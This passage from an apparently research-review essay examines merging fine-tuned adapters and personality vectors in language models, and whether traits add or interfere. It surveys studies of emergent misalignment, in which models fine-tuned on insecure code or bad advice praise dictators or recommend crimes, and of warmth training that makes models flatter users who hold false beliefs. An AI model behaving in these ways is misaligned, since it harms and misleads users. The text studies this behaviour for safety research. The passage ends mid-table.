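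DARE may not remove much interference. On average, the thinned updates still add up to A + B, so each layer computes roughly what it would with the plain sum, plus some noise. DARE should then do about as well as plain addition. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *New LoRA Skills Should Read but Never Write*, merged adapters in two language models and tested them on four groups of tasks. Task arithmetic and DARE both averaged 0.458 and were within a point of each other in all eight comparisons.

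### What is special about LoRA

The cross terms B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, which appear when a developer adds thin matrices instead of their products, mix up the two adapters. The matrix A determines which inputs an adapter responds to, and B determines what it writes into the layer's output. The cross term B₁A₂ therefore produces the first adapter's output in response to the second adapter's inputs. Averaging the thin matrices gives

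½(B₁ + B₂) · ½(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

Each trained update keeps a quarter of its strength, whereas averaging the products would keep half.

The cross terms also depend on which pair of thin matrices training happens to produce. Infinitely many pairs describe the same update, because (BR)(R⁻¹A) equals BA for any invertible r × r matrix R. For example, flipping the signs of both B and A leaves BA unchanged. Suppose a developer merges an adapter with a sign-flipped copy of itself. Averaging the products gives BA, but averaging the thin matrices gives ½(B − B) · ½(A − A), which is zero, so the merged model loses the whole update.

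Adding the adapters' matrix products avoids cross terms between adapters, but Li and colleagues use these terms deliberately in their method, READ. It lets each new adapter respond to the inputs of older adapters but prevents it from writing into their outputs. READ trains these links on data from all the tasks so far, so it goes beyond merging in the strict sense. Rewriting the same adapters with different pairs of thin matrices changed scores by 2.8 points on average. Putting every adapter into a standard form first reduced this change to 0.7 points.

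Even correctly added products can interfere. An adapter of rank r is a sum of r pieces, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction. Jeong, Lee and Yoon (2026), in *Preference-Aligned LoRA Merging*, found that a few of these directions dominate the effect on the tasks' losses. Merging can weaken those directions and overemphasize less important ones, and a single scaling factor per adapter can't correct this.

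Jeong and colleagues merged eight adapters for a small image model. Task arithmetic kept 63.8% of the separate models' accuracy and TIES kept 64.9%. Task arithmetic kept about 77% for full fine-tunes of a model of the same size, judging by the figures Yadav and colleagues report. For the adapters, retention with task arithmetic ranged from about 97% on photographs of scenes to 42% on traffic signs and house numbers. Jeong and colleagues then built a set of directions shared by all the adapters and tuned the strength of each one separately, which raised average retention to 76.3%.

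Li and colleagues found much worse losses when they merged adapters for six tasks from GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. In Llama-3.2-3B, task arithmetic averaged −0.083 on a scale that can go below zero, and TIES averaged 0.047. READ reached 0.823 with the same adapters, though it also used further training. RegMean, an older merging rule, reached 0.631 without further training. Its merged weights are calculated to keep each layer's outputs close to those of the separate models on their own inputs. Plain addition therefore lost much of what the adapters had learned, even though it was recoverable. The losses also depended on the tasks. On BBH, a set of reasoning puzzles, task arithmetic scored 0.421, close to READ's 0.445.

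### Two facts that do not chain

Even if both updates survive a merge intact, the model may be unable to use them together. Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Position* with invented facts. They considered one adapter trained on the fact that Zint's spouse is Frosk and another trained on the fact that Frosk lives in London, and asked whether the combined model can work out where Zint's spouse lives.

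Their argument starts with a one-layer model. The smallest update that changes a single fact has the form

ΔW = (new − old) kᵀ / ‖k‖²

where k is the model's internal representation of the prompt, and "new" and "old" are vectors for the new and previous answers. If the model sees the same prompt again, the update replaces the old answer with the new one. For a different prompt q, it makes the same change in proportion to the overlap k·q. The question about Zint's spouse's home overlaps with both learned prompts, so adding the updates shifts the output by

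(k₁·q / ‖k₁‖²)(Frosk − old₁) + (k₂·q / ‖k₂‖²)(London − old₂)

The result blends two answers. The model never first finds Frosk and then looks up where Frosk lives. The second overlap comes only from the words about residence, which every residence prompt shares, so if the second adapter has learned where many people live, London has no advantage over the other cities.

The additive prediction holds exactly in this one-layer model. Neither adapter alone can answer the question, and adding their effects doesn't change that.

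Real language models have many layers and might do the lookup in steps, so Chen and colleagues tested six of them, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They combined the adapters by averaging them or by routing, which selects adapters according to the input. Accuracy stayed below 10%, even when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

Accuracy rose to between 73.5% and 95.1% when both adapters also trained on worked examples of two-step reasoning about other, made-up people. It stayed below 12% when the same examples left out the written reasoning. Examples about partly different relationships, such as where people study, still raised accuracy to between 43% and 92%. So a model can chain separately learned facts, but the developer has to know in advance what kind of combination the model will need and include examples of it in both training sets.

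A chatbot fine-tuned separately for warmth and candor could face a similar problem. Gently correcting someone who is upset takes more than being warm and correcting errors, and perhaps neither fine-tune included examples of it. This is only an analogy, because Chen and colleagues tested facts and math problems rather than dispositions.

### An audit of four public adapters

Some apparent interference comes from faulty adapters. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) collected public adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and kept only those whose settings file named exactly this base model and whose update was large enough to have an effect. Four adapters passed, for math, code, general language tasks and medicine. They merged these in several ways and tested the merged models on GSM8K and on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems.

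| | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 70.7% | 62.8% |
| Sum at full strength | 60.3% | 44.5% |
| Sum at half strength | 70.5% | 56.1% |
| TIES | 71.2% | 54.3% |
| DARE | 62.2% | 45.7% |

The standard errors are about 1.3 points on GSM8K and 4 points on HumanEval. As expected, DARE did about as well as the plain sum.

Aharon and colleagues also tested each adapter alone, so their separate effects on GSM8K, a test of grade-school math, can be added up. The code adapter lowered the score by 2.2 points, the general adapter by 5.3 and even the math adapter by 4.7, while the medical adapter raised it by 1.6. Together these changes predict a drop of 10.6 points, and the merged model's score fell by about 10.5. The match is this close partly by luck, because the prediction error combines noise from six scores and could have a standard error of up to 5 points. Still, adding the separate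 effects can explain the GSM8K result without any further interference.

On HumanEval, Aharon and colleagues tested only the code adapter separately, and it lowered the score by 3 points. The score fell by 18 points after merging, but without separate results for the other three adapters, nobody can tell whether that drop was larger than the sum of the four individual effects.

A repeat of the GSM8K experiment used two adapters for Mistral-7B, another language model. One adapter raised the score by 2.9 points and the other lowered it by 13.3. Adding the two changes gives a predicted drop of 10.4 points, but the merged model lost only 5.1.

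Two of the original Llama adapters failed the checks. One had an update so small that it had no effect. The other was publicly listed as an adapter for Llama 3.1, but its developer had trained it on Llama 3. When Aharon and colleagues swapped these two into the set of four in place of the code and medical adapters, the drop on GSM8K grew from 9.2 points, measured in a rerun of the original merge, to 21.7. When they added each faulty adapter separately to the original four, the one trained on Llama 3 caused nearly all the damage.

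This kind of mistake is easy to make. In a random sample of 80 public adapters that came up in searches for two base models, only six passed both checks, though many of the others probably work well on the model their developers intended. A quick comparison of outputs on ten short prompts didn't reveal the faulty adapter, because its effect looked about as large as a normal adapter's.

### Merging models found in the wild

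*A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) tested merging on a larger scale. The study took four base models with twelve public fine-tunes each, merged random subsets of two to twelve fine-tunes using six methods, and tested the merged models on sixteen standard benchmarks. The fine-tunes' purposes included medicine, finance, Italian and the removal of refusals.

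Task arithmetic was the only method that reliably gave a noticeable improvement. With two fine-tunes, it beat the base model in about half of the merges, and with six or more it always did. The gains were small, about 1 percentage point on average with all twelve. TIES gained 0.1 to 0.2 points on average. Two methods that rearrange the main directions of the updates made the models worse, and one of them lowered scores by more than 5 points with twelve fine-tunes. The individual fine-tunes scored 1.1 points below their base models on average, so task arithmetic improved the models by combining fine-tunes that were mostly harmful alone.

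The "task arithmetic" in this study was an average, because the software divided the sum by the number of models. If twelve updates are perpendicular and equally long, their sum is about 3.5 times as long as one update, but their average is 0.29 times as long. The merged model therefore stayed close to the base model. When Hitit and colleagues turned off the division, accuracy fell quickly as they increased the strength.

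The study therefore provides little evidence that simple addition preserves twelve different skills. It suggests that adding a very small fraction of each update slightly improves general performance. The study may also put TIES at a slight disadvantage. In the four-weight example, the TIES result is almost as long as the plain sum and nearly twice as long as the average. In the study, TIES lost accuracy as its strength increased, so Hitit and colleagues ran it at a strength of 0.1, which left little room for gains.

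They also merged six fine-tunes, three for math and three for medicine. The merged model scored nearly the same in each field as a merge of only the three fine-tunes from that field. This fits the additive view, under which updates for different inputs should interfere little, but averaging may have contributed to this result because it reduced each update to a sixth of its original strength.

### Bad adapters and badly chosen strengths

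Defenders of the additive view can reply that much of the measured interference comes from poor adapters or from applying changes too strongly. The audit supports the point about poor adapters, and a study by Chen and colleagues likely offers another example. They averaged two adapters for math word problems in a math-specialized model, and its accuracy on harder problems fell from 68% to 34%. The model normally solved problems with the help of code, but the adapters had trained on plain-language solutions, which the researchers suspect suppressed its usual method.

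Poor adapters can't explain all of the interference. Jeong et al. and Li et al. merged adapters trained for the tests in question, on the right base models, and plain addition still lost a third of the accuracy in one case and nearly all of the performance in another.

Strength matters too. Song and Zheng give a bound for averaging two models:

loss(average) − average of the two losses ≤ (L/8) ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

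L limits how sharply the loss can curve. Halving both updates cuts both the bound and the cross term to a quarter. But the bound assumes that both models are near a minimum of the same loss. A model trained for warmth is probably not near a minimum of the loss for candor, so the bound offers little assurance about merging it with a model trained for candor.

In the audit, halving the strength restored the GSM8K score almost completely. None of the four adapters had clearly improved that score, so weakening them gave up no gains on the test. Aharon and colleagues acknowledge that this partly explains the recovery. A developer who halves the strength of a warmth update, however, will usually lose some of the warmth. In experiments by Yadav and colleagues, task arithmetic with a tuned strength still scored more than 15 points below the separate T5-large models.

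The reply therefore explains much of the damage in merges of public adapters, but not the losses that remain when the adapters are suitable and their strengths are tuned. Those losses could still be additive. To find out, researchers would have to test every adapter alone on every task, at the strength used in the merge.

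## The view that training one trait brings in a whole character

The persona view starts with what a single fine-tune changes, while additivity and interference concern how two weight updates interact. To predict vast amounts of human text well, a language model has to learn in pretraining to imitate many kinds of writers and characters. Fine-tuning data for a new trait are then evidence about which character is speaking. The update makes the model more likely to imitate characters who have the trait, so it picks up their other traits too.

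Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, set out this view for AI assistants and credit earlier writers with the idea. They call the character that answers users the Assistant. They predict that training a model to give reply y to prompt x will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would say y in response to x. In one of their examples, a model that had learned to use archaic bird names also stated that the United States has 38 states. Nobody trained it on the number of states, but a writer who uses those names probably lived in the nineteenth century.

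Marks and colleagues describe the idea in words, but Bayes' rule fits their description. Let P(c) be the weight that a model gives to character c before fine-tuning, and P(D | c) the probability that c would write the training data D. Then

P(c | D) ∝ P(c) · P(D | c)

and for two data sets

P(c | D₁, D₂) ∝ P(c) · P(D₁ | c) · P(D₂ | c)

The model's behavior is the average of the characters' behavior, weighted by these probabilities. For the developer who wants a warm and candid chatbot, again with invented numbers, each data set could multiply the weight of the characters who fit it by ten, rule out one who doesn't, and leave the plain assistant's weight unchanged.

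| Character | Agrees with false claims | Starting weight | After warmth data | After candor data | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain assistant | 20% | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Flatterer | 80% | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Harsh critic | 5% | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Kind mentor | 5% | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Average agreement | | 23% | 37% | 9% | 6% |

Warmth training alone raises agreement by 14 points and candor training alone lowers it by 14, so if the effects were additive, training on both would leave agreement at the base model's 23%. Instead it falls to 6%, because the kind mentor is the only character who fits both data sets well. A model without a kind mentor character would revert to the plain assistant and lose both trained traits. A developer who saw only that result would probably call it interference.

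The logarithms of the weights add in this example, so the persona view is compatible with addition on a hidden scale, but it predicts that the behavior itself often won't add. The calculation also assumes that a single model is trained on both data sets. Merging two finished updates would give the same result only if each update multiplied the characters' weights by the same factors whether or not the other was applied.

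Marks and colleagues expect a model to behave something like an actor with inconsistent stage directions when no character fits its training. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8. The model worked out that the statement was true, answered that it was incorrect, and then changed its answer. Their best guess is that the model was combining a knowledgeable character with a habit of answering "no" to simple arithmetic questions. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the behavior.

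### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

The persona view gets most of its support from emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples in which the assistant answers a coding request with insecure code. The models then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answers to questions unrelated to code. Nadaf recounts that in a control experiment, fine-tuning on the same code caused much less broad misalignment when the examples presented it as material for a security course.

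The control is important because the two data sets contain nearly the same code. Nadaf contrasts the inference account, in which the data are evidence about their author, with an accumulation account, in which training changes whatever directions in the network help to produce insecure code, and some of these also affect other behavior. If accumulation were the full explanation, the educational version should do about as much damage. Under the inference account, it should do little, because helping with a security course is not a sign of malice.

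A related technique, inoculation prompting, changes the user's prompt to explicitly request insecure code. Marks and colleagues report that this keeps the model from becoming broadly misaligned. But *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites experiments by Dubiński and colleagues in which, after inoculation, the misalignment did not appear in general tests but still appeared on prompts that resembled the training data. The change of character may therefore apply only in some contexts.

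Betley and colleagues chose the wider set of 48 questions in advance, so the 6% rate of misaligned answers on it is a better guide to how broad the effect is than the 20% rate on eight selected questions.

Open models fine-tuned on insecure code were hard to study. The most clearly misaligned one, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, gave misaligned answers 6% of the time and incoherent ones 33% of the time. Turner and colleagues got a cleaner effect in 2025 by replacing the code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports. Each training example paired an innocent question with a harmful answer. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and 99% of answers were coherent. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. A single rank-1 adapter in one layer was enough to produce misaligned answers 9.5% to 21.5%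 of the time, depending on the data.

### A shared direction, up to a point

If separate fine-tunes strengthen similar characters, they should change a model's activations in similar ways. Soligo, Turner and colleagues, in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, looked for such a change in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They computed

d = average activation on misaligned answers − average activation on aligned answers

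Adding the direction d to the original chat model's activations produced up to 50% misaligned answers. Scaling d to length 1 and replacing each activation h with h − (h·d)d removes the direction. Removing a direction taken from a small medical-advice fine-tune also cut misaligned answers in a larger sports fine-tune from 20.2% to 4.5%.

The rank-1 adapters complicate this result. Such an adapter writes only one direction into the activations, and that direction was nearly perpendicular to d at the same layer (cosine similarity 0.04), even though both cause misalignment. Their effects were more alike later in the model, where steering with either direction changed the activations in ways that had a cosine similarity of 0.42. Two nearly perpendicular changes can therefore bring out the same behavior, so anyone combining fine-tunes should be wary of relying on Ilharco and colleagues' hope that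 nearly perpendicular updates would not interfere with each other.

Soligo and colleagues found that, in a model with nine rank-1 adapters, six adapters contributed to general misalignment and two specialized in bad medical advice. The model had apparently learned some of the narrow habit along with a broader change.

The shared direction also depends on the kind of training data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, extracted directions from different fine-tunes of Olmo, an open language model. The directions for medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those for medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%, while removing its own direction lowered them to 1.3%. If fine-tuning does bring in a whole malicious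 character, insecure code and bad medical advice probably bring in different ones.

### Features that look like characters

A direction that separates harmful from harmless answers need not represent a character. Sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break a model's activations into many features with only a few active at a time, give more detail. Researchers interpret each feature by looking at the text that activates it. Marks and colleagues cite a "toxic persona" feature that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o. It strongly controls emergent misalignment and is also active on quotes from morally questionable characters.

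In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched for similar features in four open-weight models. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security, and another copy on good answers from the same field. Comparing the copies isolates the effect of the harmful answers. Most features that shifted had no obvious link to alignment. But features for manipulation, sarcasm, role-play and attempts to get around safety rules became more active, while features for refusal and for being an assistant became less active.

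Vetter and colleagues then selected 126 features and strengthened them one at a time in the original models. About a fifth produced coherent misaligned answers. In Gemma 3 27B, one feature that responds to requests for an "uncensored" or "evil" assistant raised the rate of such answers to 62%, whereas harmful fine-tuning never raised it above 35%. This feature is an outlier, as the best features in the other three models reached 16 to 35%, and the average selected feature in those models reached 2 to 5%. Still, features picked at random from those that had shifted averaged at most 0.2%.

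The features don't all seem to belong to one villainous character. In Gemma 2, one feature produced declarations of world domination and another produced rigid moral rules about gender. Misalignment could also be suppressed, sometimes most effectively by strengthening a good character. When Vetter and colleagues strengthened a feature for the assistant role in the Llama model trained on bad medical advice, misaligned answers fell from 22.9% to 1.7%. Nadaf also prevented misalignment in a Qwen model by blocking a set of persona-related directions throughout fine-tuning.

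Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated each feature, to see what kind of text the features represent. Villains, domination and manipulation came up repeatedly in the top-ranked documents, often in blogs and on fan pages about fictional characters. The models' pretraining data are secret, so this ranking can't establish which documents the models learned the features from.

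Fine-tuning on the documents themselves barely caused misalignment, even after a model had cleaned up the text and added matching user prompts. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that was also incoherent 32% of the time. Vetter and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini write question-and-answer pairs inspired by the documents. Training on these pairs raised Gemma 3's misalignment rate to 10.4%, with fewer than 10% of its answers incoherent. Training on pairs inspired by random documents gave a rate of 4.0%.

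One interpretation the researchers offer is that fine-tuning attaches an existing character to the assistant role. That would fit the persona view, because a harmful reply from the assistant is evidence that the assistant is a villain in a way that a story about a villain is not. The researchers can't yet tell whether the question-and-answer format or the model-written wording made the difference.

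### Selecting a character or blurring them all

Harmful fine-tuning may also damage a model's ability to play characters. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) had models play 100 different people and rate 30 moral statements from 0 to 5, ten times as each person. GPT-4o gave a 0 or a 5 in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 48% after fine-tuning on secure code, and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code.

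Answers also became less stable when the same person rated the same statement again. Costa and Vicente measure stability as 1 divided by the average standard deviation of the repeated ratings. It fell by an average of 75% across four models after fine-tuning on insecure code and by 60% after fine-tuning on secure code, so most of the loss occurred with either kind of code.

They looked for a matching change inside Qwen3-235B. If the λ's are the variances of the model's representations of different people along their main directions, then

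PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

measures how many directions the variation effectively uses. Variation spread evenly over ten directions gives a PR, or participation ratio, of 10, and variation along a single direction gives 1. Moving every character equally far toward a villain would leave it unchanged. After fine-tuning on insecure code, the PR in the last layer was 10.5% below the original model's, a drop about 7 points larger than secure code caused. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference between the two was only half a point, so this evidence is modest.

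When the original models played toxic characters, they gave low ratings to statements about care and fairness. But most of the models fine-tuned on insecure code rated these statements highly when they answered without a role. Selecting one of those toxic characters doesn't reproduce that pattern. Costa and Vicente think selection and collapse may both occur.

The difference matters for combining traits. If a fine-tune only selects a character, a second fine-tune can presumably select another, but if it blurs the distinctions between characters, later training may be less able to select a particular one. Costa and Vicente did not add a second trait to test this.

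### Warmth and flattery

Training a model to have an ordinary, desirable trait can also give it other traits. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people who want to seem warm often soften hard truths and avoid contradicting others. They expected human text to link warmth with these habits, so that a model trained to be warm would pick them up. The errors of their warm models mostly fit that expectation. The warm models' error rate exceeded that of the originals by 7.4 percentage points on plain questions, 11.9 when the user expressed sadness, and 5.2 when the user expressed admiration or deference toward the model.

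The side effects were fairly specific and look more like the faults of a tactful friend than a general decline. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on tests of general knowledge and math, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also wrote shorter replies, but a gap of 7.0 points remained after adjusting for length.

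Ibrahim and colleagues also made three of the original models warmer with a system prompt. Errors rose again, though by a smaller amount and less consistently than after fine-tuning. A prompt doesn't change the weights, so part of the link between warmth and inaccuracy must exist before any warmth training.

The link may instead come from the models' earlier training rather than from human characters, since people who compared answers may have rewarded warmth over correctness. Ibrahim and colleagues consider both explanations possible and suggest training on replies that are both warm and honest, such as a skilled therapist's disagreement with a client. On the persona view, such replies would move the model toward the character of a kind mentor and away from that of a flatterer.

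### Characters trained on purpose

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) train a whole character deliberately. They first write a constitution, a list of about ten first-person statements describing the character. A larger model plays this character, and they train a smaller model to prefer the larger model's replies to its own. The smaller model then writes descriptions of itself and conversations with itself, which serve as further training data. They create eleven characters this way, including a loving one, a sarcastic one and a malicious one, in each of three small models.

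To measure the result, the researchers offered each model a choice between two traits from a list of about 150 and told it to adopt one without revealing which. A judge model then guessed the choice from the reply. The researchers used 25,000 such choices to calculate a score for each trait, much as chess federations rate players from their games.

Training strengthened the traits in the constitution and weakened opposite ones, although the constitutions describe only desired behavior. The loving constitution, for example, made the models less inclined to be arrogant. It also made the three models more alike, raising the average correlation between their rankings of the traits from 0.44 to 0.87.

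This is weaker evidence than it may seem that training one trait brings in others. The larger model played the whole character, so its replies probably already showed many of the 150 traits. Emergent misalignment is a better test, because a model trained on insecure code can't have copied its opinions about dictators from that code.

The trained characters were more than a surface style. When a user told the models to stop role-playing, the trained models stayed in character more reliably than models that had only a system prompt. But the results don't confirm that affection makes a model less accurate. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the loving version of Qwen scored 47.4%, down from 54.7%, but a candid version, trained to tell hard truths, fell almost as far, to 47.9%. In the other two models, the loving version scored about the same as the original or better. TruthfulQA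 doesn't include users who state false beliefs, and in the experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, warmth reduced accuracy more when users stated them.

### Small effects and selected questions

Training on insecure code has little effect on many models. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) notes that, within the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, Turner and colleagues saw emergent misalignment from insecure code only in versions specialized for code. In Nadaf's own fine-tunes of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, insecure code produced 1.8 to 5.2% misaligned answers and the educational version, the control that best supports the persona view, produced 4.5 to 8.0%. The control therefore failed in this model. Nadaf did find the expected difference in the first training step, where insecure code moved the model toward harmful answers more strongly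 than the educational version did, but only by about 7%.

Other data have much larger effects. In every model and field Vetter and colleagues tried, 17 to 35% of answers were misaligned after training on harmful data, compared with at most 0.4% after training on harmless data. The choice of harmful examples also matters. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that one selection of 5% of the harmful data led to 20% misaligned answers and another to as much as 60%. This may be because some examples are stronger evidence of malice than others, but the result doesn't prove it.

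The eight standard test questions are also a weakness. One is how to make a quick buck, and a model trained on risky financial advice can answer it harmfully without leaving its training topic. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* therefore counts an answer as emergent misalignment only if a classifier places it outside the fine-tuning domain. Turner and colleagues also checked for overlap and found that 90% of the misaligned answers from their extreme-sports model had nothing to do with sport.

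Li and colleagues criticize the persona view, but their data help answer this objection. They fine-tuned four models on insecure code and tested them on 2,000 prompts from real chats. The average harm score was 28 out of 100, so the effect extends well beyond eight questions. A judge model assigned these scores, which agreed only moderately with human ratings.

### Does limited adapter rank force a broad change?

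Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, suspects that LoRA adapters cause the broad misalignment. An adapter of limited rank has little room for new, task-specific features, so training may instead amplify an existing character who would write insecure code. This is a version of the persona view, but it would make the problem avoidable. An adapter of very low rank couldn't learn much at all, and one of very high rank could learn the narrow task directly, so misalignment should peak at a rank in between.

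Cundy trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three random seeds per rank. Misalignment peaked at a rank of about 50. But Cundy acknowledges that the average rate was only about 2%, that most of the effect came from two questions, and that some misalignment remained at the highest ranks.

Experiments without low-rank adapters count against the hypothesis. Turner and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and up to 36% of its answers were misaligned. Costa and Vicente fully fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, and its alignment score fell from 93 to 42 out of 100. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained their warm version of GPT-4o without adapters, and it became less accurate, as their other warm models did. Turner and colleagues also built a rank-1 adapter, which had a strong effect where Cundy expected a weak one.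 A developer probably can't avoid untrained traits by choosing a larger adapter.

### Distance from the training data

A more serious objection is that the harm may spread by ordinary similarity. Li and colleagues predicted where it would appear by examining the models before fine-tuning. For each test prompt they calculated

distance = 1 − cos(h, m)

where h is the original model's activation for the prompt and m is its average activation for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers. The average rank correlation was −0.73 over twelve combinations of model and data.

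Li and colleagues compared this with models instructed to be evil. On the 2,000 chat prompts, the correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.75 for four fine-tuned models. For the same four models with the evil instructions, it averaged −0.08 and ranged from −0.66 to +0.69. They conclude that fine-tuning doesn't simply switch on a general evil persona.

The format of the training data also had a large effect. Rewriting bad medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, cut misalignment by about half on average. The drop for code rewritten as advice is a little surprising, since advice resembles the test questions in form more than code does.

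The correlations may overstate how well distance predicts any single answer, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts. Distance is also a better guide to where harmful answers appear than to what they contain. Unlike distance, a shared character might explain why training on insecure code leads a model to praise dictators.

Defenders of the persona view can also say that the character depends on context. If an assistant sabotages code, that is mainly evidence about how it treats people who ask for code, and weaker evidence about how it treats people who ask for a recipe. This version of the view fits the correlation but is vaguer. To predict a combined model's behavior, a developer would need to know which character each fine-tune selects and for which prompts.

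*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) suggests that personas may be only a high-level description that correlates with the real mechanism, and that models may partly be forgetting their earlier safety training. The steering experiments weaken the case for the first possibility, because strengthening a single feature caused misalignment, but forgetting is harder to rule out.

Marks and colleagues are themselves unsure how completely the Assistant character explains a model's behavior. According to Anthropic's announcement of the *persona selection model*, models may become less persona-like with longer and more intensive training after pretraining, and this kind of training already grew substantially during 2025.

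### Side effects can still add

Nearly all of these experiments trained one disposition at a time, so a defender of the additive view can accept most of the results and count the misalignment and the flattery as side effects, which the additive prediction already includes. The persona view's prediction differs only if the side effects of one fine-tune depend on what the other contains, as in the kind mentor example.

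The experiments by Betley and colleagues on educational code come closest to testing this. Requests for course material presumably do little to a model by themselves, yet adding them to insecure code removed most of the misalignment that the code otherwise caused. The two effects don't add, because the request changes what the code implies about its author. But the request and the code appeared together in every example. Separately trained warmth and candor updates share no examples, so merging them may preserve side effects that training on replies that are both warm and candid would have prevented.

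## Do several traits keep their strength when merged?

Personality traits test the three views more directly than traffic signs or math problems do, because several traits can shape the same sentence. In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) separately trained and then merged the Big Five, psychology's standard list of traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency toward anxiety and other negative emotions). For each trait, they fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 dialogues expressing a high level of it and another on 10,000 expressing a low level. They then subtracted the original model's weights from those of each of the ten fine-tuned models to get ten personality vectors.

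To measure the traits, they interviewed each model using the 44 items of a standard personality questionnaire, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5. On a sample of 400 answers, its scores correlated at 0.92 with those of human raters. Most of the fine-tunes changed the score for their target trait substantially. Training for low agreeableness lowered the agreeableness score from 4.24 to 1.33, and training for high extraversion raised the extraversion score from 2.80 to 4.48.

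Sun and colleagues added each vector on its own to the original model at twenty strengths from 0.1 to 2.0. Trait scores rose with strength (correlation above 0.9), and strengths above 1 exaggerated the trait beyond what fine-tuning had produced. At double strength, the low-agreeableness model generated a self-introduction that described it as a winner and the reader as "just a pawn in my game".

They then merged five vectors at once, one for each trait. Each trait could be high or low, which gives 32 combinations. They built each combination at four strengths, from 0.1 to 0.4 per vector. The table shows the correlation between the intended strengths and the questionnaire scores, averaged over the five traits.

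| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.575 | 0.548 |
| Plain sum with DARE | 0.646 | 0.613 |
| TIES | 0.577 | 0.313 |
| Prompt only, no merging | 0.834 | 0.883 |

Sun and colleagues blame interference for the drop from above 0.9 to about 0.58. The ten vectors had cosine similarities above 0.3, so they overlap much more than the nearly perpendicular task vectors of Ilharco and colleagues. DARE, which randomly drops entries from each vector and rescales the rest, raised the correlation in nine of ten trait-model comparisons. This gives some support to their explanation, though it is a little surprising because DARE leaves the sum unchanged on average.

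### A narrower range also lowers the correlation

The two correlations come from very different ranges of strength. Single vectors went up to 2.0, but merged ones only to 0.4, because five vectors with a total strength above 2.0 made the model worse at following instructions. With the same noise, a narrower range gives a lower correlation. If a trait's score changes by b for each unit of strength, the strengths have a standard deviation of σ, and the scores have noise of size n, then

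r = bσ / √(b²σ² + n²)

If low-trait vectors count as negative strengths, the standard deviation of the strengths (σ) is about 1.20 for the single vectors and 0.27 for the merged ones. Even without interference, this narrower range would reduce a correlation of 0.95 to 0.57 and a correlation of 0.90 to 0.43.

This calculation assumes that scores follow a straight line. Some of the scatter in the single-vector results probably comes from scores leveling off near 1 and 5, which would matter less at low strengths. Some interference is therefore still possible, but the drop is weak evidence of it. The comparison with prompts is also uneven, because the prompts used words such as "very" and weren't limited to faint versions of a trait.

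Correlation doesn't measure additivity. If the high-extraversion vector also raises agreeableness, agreeableness scores will vary with the extraversion setting and correlate less closely with their own setting, even if every effect adds exactly. Five traits could also each lose half their strength in the merge while their scores still correlate perfectly with their settings.

Sun and colleagues could have tested directly whether the trait shifts add up, because their 200 single-vector models include all ten vectors at strengths of 0.1 to 0.4. They could have predicted the shifts in each of the 128 merged models by adding those from the five matching single-vector models, but they report only the correlations with strength.

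Scaling a personality vector may control even a single trait less reliably than the first results suggest. In *Fusian*, Chen and Pan (2026) scaled vectors in Qwen3-14B for the eight Myers-Briggs preferences, a different set of personality categories. The correlation between requested and measured intensity averaged 0.62. It was 0.84 for both "thinking" and "feeling" and −0.15 for "intuition". They ran this test to compare the method with their own, which scored 0.88.

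### What the vectors have in common

All ten personality vectors come from dialogues in which someone talks like a person with feelings and habits, so each vector should contain a shared part as well as its own trait. Merging five vectors adds the shared part five times and each trait only once. If the five vectors have equal length and pairwise cosines of 0.3, the shared part of their sum is about 1.5 times as long as the trait parts combined.

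The part that the vectors share may explain the limit on total strength. A single vector didn't noticeably harm instruction following at any strength up to 2.0. Five vectors at 0.4 contain as much of the shared part as one vector at 2.0, and the harm appeared just above that total. The effects of this unwanted shared part could be adding up as expected. Testing a single vector at 2.5 would help check this, but Sun and colleagues stopped at 2.0.

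The subtraction experiment also suggests that the vectors have a large part in common. If each vector contained only its own trait, subtracting the low-openness vector from the original model would make the model more open.

| | Original model | High-trait vector subtracted | Low-trait vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
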